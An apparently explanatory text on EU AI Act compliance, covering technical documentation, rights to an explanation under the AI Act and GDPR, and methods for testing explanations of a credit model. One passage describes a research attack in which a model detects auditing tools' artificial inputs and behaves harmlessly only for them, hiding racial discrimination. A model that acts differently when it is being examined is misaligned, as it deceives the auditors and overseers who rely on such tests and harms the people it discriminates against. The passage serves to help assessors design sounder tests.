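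### The declaration and the public database

The declaration of conformity is a short signed statement, without test results, that the system complies with the Act. It identifies the system and the provider, and lists the standards applied and any notified body involved. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data-protection law.

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database before marketing them. Each entry includes the system's purpose, a brief description of its data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity, and the instructions for use. Once the rules apply, a rejected borrower who finds out which credit model the bank used could therefore look up its accuracy for people of the same age. Providers register police and migration systems without the instructions, in a closed section that only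 the Commission and certain authorities can read. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers.

Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption make a shorter entry. In 2026, legislators deleted two items from it, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The public can still see which condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets it.

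### Annex IV for a credit-scoring model

Annex IV has nine points. The right-hand column shows what each could mean for a company that sells a credit-scoring model to banks.

| Point | Subject | Content for the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description | Purpose, version, links to the bank's software, instructions for use |
| 2 | Design and development | General logic, main design choices, training data, planned retraining, security, signed and dated test reports |
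| 3 | Functioning and control | Limitations, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harm, oversight by loan officers |
| 4 | Choice of metrics | Why the company measures wrongful rejections as well as overall accuracy |
| 5 | Risk management | The risks the company identified, what it did about them and what risk remains |
| 6 | Changes | A history of releases and the reasons for them |
| 7 | Standards | Cited standards applied, or a detailed description of the company's own solutions |
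| 8 | Declaration of conformity | A copy |
| 9 | Monitoring after sale | The monitoring plan, including how client banks report defaults and complaints |

Point 7 will be long for now, because the only cited standard, EN 18286, does not cover Articles 9 to 15. For point 9, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. The original Act would have made the template compulsory.

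The next table gives invented entries for three of these items.

| Item | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (1a) | "Supports financial decisions." | "Estimates the risk that an adult applying for a consumer loan or mortgage in Ireland will default within two years. Not for business loans. Version 4.2 replaces 4.1 and adds loans from 2022." |
| Training data (2d) | "A large, high-quality set of past loans." | "412,000 loans that six banks granted from 2014 to 2022. We removed 3,100 with no income figure. The data exclude rejected applicants, and only 1.5% of borrowers were over seventy." |
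| Accuracy for groups (3) | "95% accurate, with no significant bias." | "Tested on 20,000 loans from 2023. The model would have approved 90% of borrowers who repaid, but only 84% of the 250 over seventy (95% interval: 79% to 88%). Our limit is 87%, so loan officers review every rejection in this group." |

An assessor can check the adequate entries but not the inadequate ones, even if those are all true. The second and third adequate entries also disclose weaknesses.

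More detail in technical documentation does not always help an assessor. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) contrast the answer "We use a bias-correction algorithm" with a fuller one, which says that the company compares its training data with several diverse datasets to keep predictions fair across groups. The fuller answer names no dataset and gives no result, so an assessor still could not tell whether the method worked.

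### The simplified form

The small and medium-sized companies that may use the simplified form have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Small mid-caps, which gained the option in 2026, have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The legislators included them to avoid suddenly burdening companies that outgrow the smaller category.

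The Commission must create the simplified documentation form, but the Act sets no deadline for doing so. Notified bodies must accept the form. A company that wants to simplify its documentation must use it and still cover every element of Annex IV.

Company size is a poor guide to possible harm, because a firm with forty employees can sell a model that scores millions of people. A simplified documentation form for small companies is not a problem if it only removes repetition, but if it also accepts less detail on training data or test results, authorities will know least about some widely used systems.

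### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It connects each claim to evidence and states the assumptions and the remaining risk. Engineers have long used them for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft. The AI Act does not require assurance cases, but Bisconti and Galisai recommend them for AI because nobody can yet explain how many systems work internally well enough to prove them safe. The evidence has to come from tests and statistics, and someone has to argue that it shows the system is safe enough.

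Part of a case for the credit model might look like this:

- **Claim:** The model does not put reliable borrowers over seventy at an unacceptable disadvantage.
- **Argument:** It approves most of them, and loan officers catch most of the wrongful rejections.
- **Evidence:** The test on 250 older borrowers, and a trial in which officers reviewed rejections that included known mistakes.
- **Assumption:** Future applicants resemble the borrowers in the test.
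- **Remaining risk:** Every borrower in the test had already passed a bank's checks, so the model may do worse on people whom banks used to reject.

A checklist would record only that the company had tested the model by age group. With an assurance case, the company also has to explain why the test supports its claim, and an assessor can challenge a particular step in that explanation. If a bank in another country buys the model, the assumption about applicants may fail, and the company can see which claim it has to re-examine. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to update the case whenever they retrain the model, use it under new conditions or change the data.

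Someone who sets out to prove a system safe may miss its hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the engineers who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the hazard. AI providers could reduce this risk by paying someone outside the development team to look for flaws in the safety argument.

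### How existing documentation compares

Nobody appears to have published a study of real Annex IV files. Companies do not yet need these files and will not have to publish them. The available studies examine public documents instead.

Sovrano and colleagues turned a draft of Annex IV and three articles of the AI Act into 65 questions and applied them to IBM's public documentation for two demonstration systems. The documentation lacked 54% of the required information for the credit-approval system and 49% for the system that estimates medical costs. But 23 of the questions concerned risk management, which neither set of documents described, so this omission explains much of the gap. IBM had also written the material as tutorials for programmers and did not intend it to satisfy the Act.

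Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% did not mention interpretability. The developers used 97 headings for information about usage alone, which makes comparison difficult. The study's eleven categories came from the cards themselves, although *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) describes the study as scoring the cards against Annex IV. Most of the cards describe general models, which the high-risk rules do not cover.

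This difference matters because Annex IV covers whole systems. *AI Cards* (2024) cites a comparison of 36 documentation methods, which found them weak at describing an entire AI system and its context of use. A bank's cut-off score and its officers' power to override the result affect borrowers as much as the model does, but neither would normally appear in a model card.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) screened 128 public software projects in areas the Act covers. Only ten met their criteria, which included naming an organisation that used the system and stating the facts that determine its risk level. They analysed two of the ten, a tool that ranks CVs and one that analyses medical scans. Of 44 facts that could affect the classification, the documentation left 38 unknown for one tool and 39 for the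 other. Some of these facts concern prohibited practices, which few developers would think to rule out in writing, so the gap is less serious than it looks.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, published in 2024, is the most relevant paper for the tumour-detection device. It scored the public documentation of fourteen CE-certified radiology products on 55 questions about trustworthy AI. The median score was 29%, with particular gaps on training data and the limits of safe use. The manufacturers may have given notified bodies much more information, but a hospital comparing products could not see it.

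### Whether paperwork displaces testing

Writing technical documentation takes time that a company could spend on testing. The tradeoff is hardest for a small firm where the same two engineers build the model, test it and write the documentation. Polished documentation is also weaker evidence of careful work now that language models can draft it, as they did for *AIReg-Bench*.

Much of the file that Annex IV requires consists of test records, including logs and signed reports, so a company that has not tested its system cannot complete it honestly. Outsiders also need these records. If an equality body suspects that last year's credit model disadvantaged older applicants, it needs to know which version the bank used, how the company tested it and what limit it set. Without those records, the company can answer that it has since replaced the model. Buscemi and colleagues treat documentation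 as a complement to tests, because documentation makes it possible to trace decisions and hold people responsible.

This reply justifies the records people need to test or challenge a system, but not every documentation requirement. Annex IV requires the provider's name, for example, and AESIA interprets this as also requiring the roles and qualifications of the staff who developed the system. The reply also depends on somebody reading the file, but under internal control an authority may never ask for it. Random retesting, as suggested earlier for certified systems, would help too, because it would reward providers for accurate records rather than long ones.

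Better tools can reduce the work of documenting and checking a system. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for documenting a system from design to monitoring after sale. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into 43 automated checks. On two systems, the checks reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. As with any self-assessment, the firm could still choose lenient thresholds.

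### Trade secrets and other companies' models

The technical file is not public, and Article 78 obliges authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets and source code. Sovrano and colleagues also note that the Act does not require providers to disclose hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses for training. Companies' worry that a detailed file could reach competitors therefore justifies keeping it confidential, but is a poor reason to leave information out.

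A provider that builds on another company's model may not have the information it needs for its technical documentation. Annex IV requires the provider to describe any pre-trained model it used and how it integrated or modified that model. For recruitment software that relies on an outside language model, Punzi and colleagues suggest asking which software versions the system uses, how updates work, and whether outside components could affect compliance. The provider cannot answer these questions reliably if its supplier changes the model without notice.

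The amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute adds fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that breach the duty to agree in writing on information and access. The duty does not cover suppliers of free, open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The Act's original preamble lets suppliers protect their trade secrets, so an agreement may still leave gaps in what they share.

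The software firm should then record what it requested, what it did not receive and which of its own tests make up for the gaps. Tests on new CVs can show whether the system treats men and women differently, but not where the model's training data came from. If the missing information is essential to showing compliance, the firm has no sound basis for signing the declaration of conformity and should find another supplier.

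## Legal duties to explain

Authorities can read a provider's technical file, but loan officers and rejected borrowers normally can't. The AI Act gives them other ways to find out how a system contributes to a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds an older right.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret and use properly |
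| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, resist over-reliance and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | A person affected by a decision | An account of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller (whoever decides how and why to use the personal data) | The person the data concern | Meaningful information about the logic involved |

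Interpreting an output is different from explaining it. A loan officer who knows that 8% of borrowers with a score of 620 default can interpret the score, but may not know why a particular applicant got it.

### Must the model itself be explainable?

*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output.

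Suppose a credit-scoring model is a neural network, and nobody can explain why it gave an applicant a low score. The company supplies error rates, a guide to what the scores mean and a list of the data the model uses. Article 13 leaves room for disagreement about whether this information is enough.

On a strict reading, the system must be able to produce reasons for its outputs. Paragraph 1 governs design and development, while paragraph 2 separately requires instructions. If a good manual for an opaque system were enough, paragraph 1 would add little. Paragraph 1 also requires the system's *operation* to be transparent, which suggests that deployers need to know something about how the system works as well as how often it is wrong.

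On a lenient reading, adequate information about an opaque model is enough. Paragraph 1 uses the word "interpret", but the legislators wrote "explain" in paragraph 3 and "explanations" in Article 86, so they presumably meant different things by the two words. They also required only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. And if every high-risk system had to be able to explain its outputs, the instructions would always have to describe that ability, and the words "where applicable" would be pointless.

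The words "where applicable" do not reliably mark what is optional, which weakens the argument based on them. Paragraph 3 also applies them to information that helps deployers interpret the output, even though paragraph 1 requires every high-risk system to be interpretable. They might mean "where technically possible" or "where another law requires it", but the article does not define them.

The lenient reading is still more plausible as a general rule, because legislators who wanted to ban opaque models from hiring, policing and medicine would probably have said so. But even under this reading, providers can't always disclose only error rates. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the provider's and deployer's other obligations, which include human oversight, and overseers need different information in different jobs. A police officer can compare the two photographs behind a face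 match, and a radiologist can examine the area that the device has marked on a scan. A loan officer has nothing comparable to examine and, without knowing what lowered a score, can't tell whether it rests on a mistaken debt record and has little basis for overriding it. A credit model therefore probably needs to come with some account of why an applicant scored badly.

The provider could meet that need and keep the neural network by adding a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered most. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help providers comply with Article 13. The forthcoming European transparency standard and the Commission's guidelines may narrow the disagreement, but only the Court of Justice can settle it.

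### Human oversight and automation bias

The provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

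Awareness is a modest aim, because a warning on the screen could make a loan officer aware of automation bias without changing how often the officer accepts a wrong score. A stronger measure would be to hide the score until the officer has recorded a provisional view of the application, though this would slow the work. How often officers accept wrong scores also depends on their workload and on whether managers discourage overrides.

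Under Article 14's stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A stadium that uses face recognition could therefore have to check its matches more carefully than the police, even though a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest.

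### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Articles 13 and 14 do not give the affected person any right to information. Article 86 does. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if:

- the deployer took a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output;
- Annex III lists the system, other than under point 2 (critical infrastructure);
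- the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree; and
- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the person's own view, so a bank can't refuse an explanation just because it thinks its decision did no harm. The right also applies when a human made the final decision. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

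A patient whose scan goes through the tumour-detection device does not have this right, because the device is high-risk through the product route and not through Annex III. The right also does not apply to a system that the provider has exempted under Article 6(3), because such a system is not high-risk. The provider's own classification can therefore deny an explanation to people who never deal with the provider.

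EU law, or national law that complies with it, can also restrict the right in Article 86 or make exceptions to it. A government might use such an exception to stop suspects from learning how the police identified them. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations, which fall under a separate directive, so a suspect who loses this right may have little else to rely on.

The article does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. Suppose a bank writes, "You scored 540, our minimum is 600, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal." This explanation describes the system's role and arguably the main element of the decision, but gives the applicant nothing to dispute.

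BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that Article 86 of the AI Act should follow the GDPR, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and the Court of Justice has defined the GDPR right by what people need it for. The consumer organisation wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

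The argument is convincing for the reasons behind a score, since an applicant can hardly use an explanation that omits them. It is less convincing for the training data, because Article 86 covers the system's role and the elements of the decision, and a bank often can't tell whether its supplier's data were biased.

Article 86 requires deployers to explain a decision only when someone asks, and it sets no deadline. BEUC wants guidelines that would require deployers to explain significant decisions unprompted, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse a request. The amended Act specifically instructs the Commission to issue guidance on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86.

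### When Article 86 takes effect

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* says the article applies from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation formally already exists.

A bank that received a request today would have good grounds to refuse it. Article 6, which sets out when a system is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers (Article 111(2), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The right will therefore probably have little effect before 2 December 2027.

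The same provision could permanently deny some people the right. For example, if a private bank keeps its old credit model without significantly changing its design, its customers may never be able to use Article 86. The GDPR has no such exemption for old systems.

### *SCHUFA*: when a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

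The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as an automated decision in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

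OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint. She then went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

In December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. OQ's case met this condition because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

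Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive for OQ, whether an exception covered it and whether SCHUFA met the conditions. The Court of Justice did not decide whether SCHUFA could keep its factors and weights secret. It also did not set how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly does, but the position is uncertain for one whose officers approve a third of such applicants.

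### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: what an explanation must contain

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, and the company challenged the order, citing trade secrets.

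An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The company had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It provided nothing further after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered that the company had done enough. CK sued again. There were also signs that the company's information was wrong, because it showed she had very good credit.

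The Viennese court that heard the new case appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data the company had used;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor; and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

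The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible way, however complex the processing is. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

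The provisional English text requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment, because a list of data alone would not describe a procedure.

The Court was right that a formula alone would have helped CK little. If she learned that a longer period at her current address would have changed the result, she could check the company's record of her address or argue that the criterion was unfair. But this kind of explanation is harder to verify than a formula. The Viennese court had worried that companies could give false information. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the good result it had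 reported and the one behind the refusal. CK still could not easily check for herself whether the new explanation was true.

### Trade secrets

If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

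This procedure protects real secrets better than full disclosure would and stops companies from withholding everything by claiming secrecy. However, it requires a person to pursue a complaint or lawsuit, and few people would do so for years over a phone contract. When the Court of Justice ruled, more than five years had passed since the Austrian decision in CK's favour, and the Viennese court still had to apply the ruling.

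Article 86 of the AI Act contains no procedure for handling trade secrets. A court could apply the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but until one does, a bank might argue that its contract with the software supplier prevents it from giving a fuller explanation.

### Which right a refused applicant can use

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The table shows how this could work for a loan applicant once the high-risk rules apply to the bank's system.

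| How the bank decided | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| It refused automatically because of the score | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR leaves out |
| An officer signed the refusal but almost always follows the score | Very likely, after *SCHUFA* | Only for anything the GDPR leaves out |
| An officer weighed the score against other evidence and often overrides it | Probably not | Yes |
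| It automatically refused a loan for a holiday | Yes | No, if the Commission keeps its draft view that travel loans are not an essential service |

BEUC takes the stricter view that Article 86 does not apply at all where the GDPR right does. But the words "only to the extent that" suggest that Article 86 still covers whatever the GDPR right does not. The GDPR right concerns the automated processing, so an applicant might still need Article 86 to learn what the loan officer contributed.

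A contribution by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a similar right. That is plausible for lending, where *SCHUFA* brought many scores under the GDPR. Article 86 matters more where people exercise real judgement. The better a bank organises its human oversight, the less likely its decisions are to count as solely automated. Its customers could then lose the GDPR right, but they would still have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

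The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives applicants for consumer loans a right to a clear explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is only partly automated. This right, too, takes precedence over Article 86, which may therefore matter more for mortgages, which the directive does not cover, and for decisions outside lending, such as hiring.

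A rejected applicant can't be expected to work out how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data-protection authorities, are preparing joint guidelines on this. In June 2026, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *A view from Brussels* (2026) that a draft could come soon and the final version could follow by the end of the year.

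### What the bank needs from the provider

Conformity assessment covers the provider's system before it is sold. The borrower's request for an explanation comes later, goes to the bank and concerns a single decision. The assessment procedures do not specifically require anyone to check whether a bank could use the system to explain a refusal.

Article 13 does not clearly require the provider of a credit-scoring system to help a bank explain scores to its customers. It ties transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of Chapter III, which does not include the right to explanation in Article 86. A provider could therefore argue that its system only has to help the bank use the score properly, and that explaining the score to customers is the bank's responsibility. The bank could answer that its officers need the reasons behind a score to oversee the system, and that the same information would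 serve the borrower. The bank's argument seems stronger for credit scoring, but the outcome depends on how strictly a court reads Article 13.

To answer a refused borrower properly, the bank needs several pieces of information, and only some of them are its own.

| What the borrower wants to know | Where the bank gets it |
|---|---|
| Which data about me did you use? | Its own records and the system's logs |
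| What does my score mean? | The provider's instructions for use |
| What lowered my score, and what would have changed the result? | An explanation function, if the provider built one |
| What else counted, and did a person review it? | Its own lending rules and the officer's notes |

The third question is the difficult one. The bank can sometimes answer it by changing one item at a time in the borrower's data and rerunning the model. If it has access to the model version that produced the score, it could find that the application would have succeeded without two missed payments. But this takes time, and the bank may miss factors that matter only in combination. The method is impossible if the provider has replaced the model and kept no copy.

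The Act gives the bank no specific right to demand an explanation function after it has bought the system. It requires a written agreement on information and technical access only between the provider and its own suppliers. The bank therefore has to negotiate before it signs. It should ask for reasons with every score, access to old model versions and permission to pass the reasons on to customers.

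The GDPR gives the bank a strong reason to insist. If the bank runs the software on its own customers' data and decides what to do with the results, it is normally the controller and must provide the explanation itself, however complex the model is. If it buys finished scores from an agency such as SCHUFA and relies heavily on them, the borrower can also ask the agency for an explanation. A firm that only sells the software and never handles applicants' data would usually owe them nothing under Article 15.

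With the right information, the bank could write a letter like this invented example: "The model gave you 540 points, and we require 600 for a loan of this size. Two missed payments since January lowered your score most. Without them, you would have scored 610. A loan officer checked the payments with your credit card company and confirmed the refusal." A borrower who had made those payments on time would know what to contest.

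A borrower who doubts the bank's explanation can complain but can't inspect the model. Market surveillance authorities can obtain documentation, datasets and, in certain cases, source code, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on AI and data protection. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for some AI systems when the amendment was adopted. Until they do, a borrower there may have to rely on the data-protection authority, which can also demand information from the bank.

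## Testing whether an explanation is good enough

An explanation can be clear and convincing but still misrepresent how a system reached its output. A letter that attributes a refusal to two missed payments reads the same whether or not those payments affected the model's output. An assessor therefore has to compare the explanation with the model, and then find out whether the explanation helps the people who receive it.

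### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | What a refused loan applicant might see |
|---|---|
| Readable model | A scorecard with the points for each answer |
| Feature attribution | "Your debt added 25 points to your risk, and your income added 15." |
| Counterfactual | "With €10,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." |
| Stated reasoning | "The applicant's debts are high for someone on this income." |

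A readable model, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) calls this property intrinsic interpretability. It adds that access to the model is not enough, since people usually cannot understand a structure of millions of parameters.

Feature attributions show how much each input contributed to a particular output. For a CT scan, this is usually a heat map highlighting the pixels that contributed most. Counterfactuals describe a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Both are popular with providers of neural networks because software can produce them even when nobody can interpret the model's internal workings.

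Stated reasoning is the text a language model writes to give reasons for an answer, either before or after giving it. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but nothing guarantees that the text describes the computation behind the answer.

### One applicant, two explanations

Suppose a credit model uses only income and debt. The average applicant has a 30% risk of default, but the model gives one applicant 70%. A Shapley attribution divides the extra 40 percentage points between the two inputs, based on what the model would predict on average with less information about the applicant.

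| Known about the applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Income only | 40% |
| Debt only | 50% |
| Income and debt | 70% |

Each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. If income comes first, it raises the risk from 30% to 40%, or 10 points. If it comes after debt, it raises the risk from 50% to 70%, or 20 points. The Shapley value is the average, so income receives 15 points. Debt adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it receives 25. The two values add up to 40 points, the full rise from 30% to 70%.

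With *n* inputs, the general formula for input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is any set of the other inputs, |*S*| is its size, and *v* is the average prediction given only the inputs in that set. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

The formula doesn't specify what it means not to know an input. When debt is treated as unknown, the software can fill it in with values from all applicants, or only from applicants with the same income. The second method can give points to an input the model ignores. If poorer applicants tend to have more debt, income will receive points even when the model uses only debt. An assessor needs to know which method the provider chose.

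To work out a counterfactual, one also needs the model's formula. The averages above fit this one:

risk (%) = 30 + 20*x* + 10*y* + 10*xy*

In this invented model, *x* is how far a person's debt exceeds the average of €8,000, and *y* is how far their income is below the average of €34,000, both in units of €10,000. Income and debt are unrelated among applicants. The refused applicant owes €18,000 and earns €24,000, so *x* and *y* are both 1 and the risk is 70%.

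If the bank lends at a risk of 40% or less, the applicant could have qualified in several ways:

- by owing €8,000 instead of €18,000;
- by earning €39,000 instead of €24,000; or
- by owing €13,000 and earning €34,000.

The attribution would have been a poor guide to these changes. With average debt, the applicant's risk would fall by 30 points, to 40%, because in this model debt counts for more when income is low. An applicant who reads that debt added 25 points might expect the risk to fall only to 45%, which is too high.

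All three counterfactuals are true, so the bank can choose which to disclose. ISO/IEC observe that an explanation may select inputs the user can control, and so favour comprehension over faithfulness to how the system works. Such an explanation helps an applicant who wants to qualify next year. But if the model also penalised the applicant's age, a letter that mentioned only debt would omit the fact most relevant to a discrimination claim.

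### Fidelity

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check. If the explanation is that the risk would drop to 40% with a debt of €8,000, the assessor can enter that debt, rerun the model and see whether it does.

An attribution needs a less direct test. The assessor can replace one input at a time with its average and measure how much the output changes. In the example, replacing the applicant's debt with the average lowers the risk by 30 points, and doing the same with income lowers it by 20. This matches the attribution's ranking of debt above income, although the amounts differ. If the attribution had ranked income first, it would have failed the test. The assessor can repeat this for a thousand applicants and report how often the top-ranked input also causes the largest change.

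Some providers explain a complicated model with a simple imitation of it, called a surrogate. ISO/IEC define "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. If a surrogate scorecard reaches the same decision as a neural network for 930 of 1,000 applicants, its behavioural accuracy is 93%. But if the network refused 200 of the 1,000 applicants and the scorecard refused only 140 of those 200, the scorecard reproduces 70% of refusals. An assessor should ask for the refusal figure separately, because refused applicants are the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

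A surrogate can match every one of the network's decisions but base them on different factors, such as postcodes instead of income. TS 6254 distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a "justification", which gives grounds sufficient for the decision, whether or not they played any part in it. Either can count as an explanation under the specification, but a justification alone would not satisfy the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires companies to describe the procedure they actually applied.

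Attribution methods can also disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had encountered conflicting explanations in their work. Practitioners often resolved such conflicts by habit, for example by preferring a familiar method. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The methods define importance differently, so disagreement does not show that all of them are wrong. However, a provider can try several and report the one that makes its model look best.

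A dishonest provider could go further and build a model that hides its discrimination from explanation tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that labelled criminal defendants as high-risk purely by race, using records of 6,172 people from Florida. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution programs, work by feeding a model altered versions of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person's. The researchers added a detector that recognised these artificial records and switched the model to a harmless rule, so it discriminated only against real people. LIME then ranked an irrelevant input, instead of race, as the main reason. SHAP was harder to fool but still often failed to rank race first.

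The attack is old, and researchers have since proposed defences, but it shows why an assessor shouldn't rely on a fidelity test that uses only artificial inputs. Comparing the model's outputs for pairs of real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar would have exposed its use of race.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heat maps by replacing the trained parameters of image-recognition networks with random ones. Some methods produced nearly the same maps afterwards, mostly by tracing edges in the picture. Such a map could outline a tumour convincingly without reflecting anything the network had learned. The test takes little computation, and the maker of a tumour-detection device could include its result in the technical file.

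### Stability

An explanation is stable if small changes in the input change it only slightly. If the refused applicant earned €1,000 more, the model's risk estimate would fall from 70% to 68%, and the Shapley values would become 13.5 points for income and 24.5 for debt. The Shapley values would change by two points in total, as would the prediction, so the explanation passes this stability test.

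Programs that estimate attributions by sampling can give different results for the same input. If one run gives debt 25 points and the next gives it 12, the applicant's explanation depends on chance. An assessor can run the program twenty times on each of a few hundred applicants and count how often the main reason changes. Taking more samples usually fixes the problem, but each explanation then takes more time and computing power.

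A stable explanation is useful only if it is also faithful to the model. Software that gave "credit history" as the reason for every refusal would be stable but useless. If a model has a sharp cut-off at an income of €25,000, an accurate explanation should change abruptly there. The assessor should therefore look for changes in the explanation that do not correspond to changes in the model's behaviour.

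Counterfactuals can be true but still seem arbitrary when compared. A bank might tell one of two nearly identical applicants to reduce their debt by €10,000 and the other to earn €15,000 more. A fixed rule for choosing among counterfactuals, such as always giving the smallest change in debt and the smallest change in income, would avoid this.

### Whether people decide better

A faithful, stable explanation may still not help a loan officer. The bank can test this directly by randomly dividing its officers into two groups and giving both the same past applications, whose outcomes it knows. One group sees only the model's recommendation, and the other also sees the explanation. In the invented results below, each group made 200 decisions, and the model's recommendation was right for 160 of the 200.

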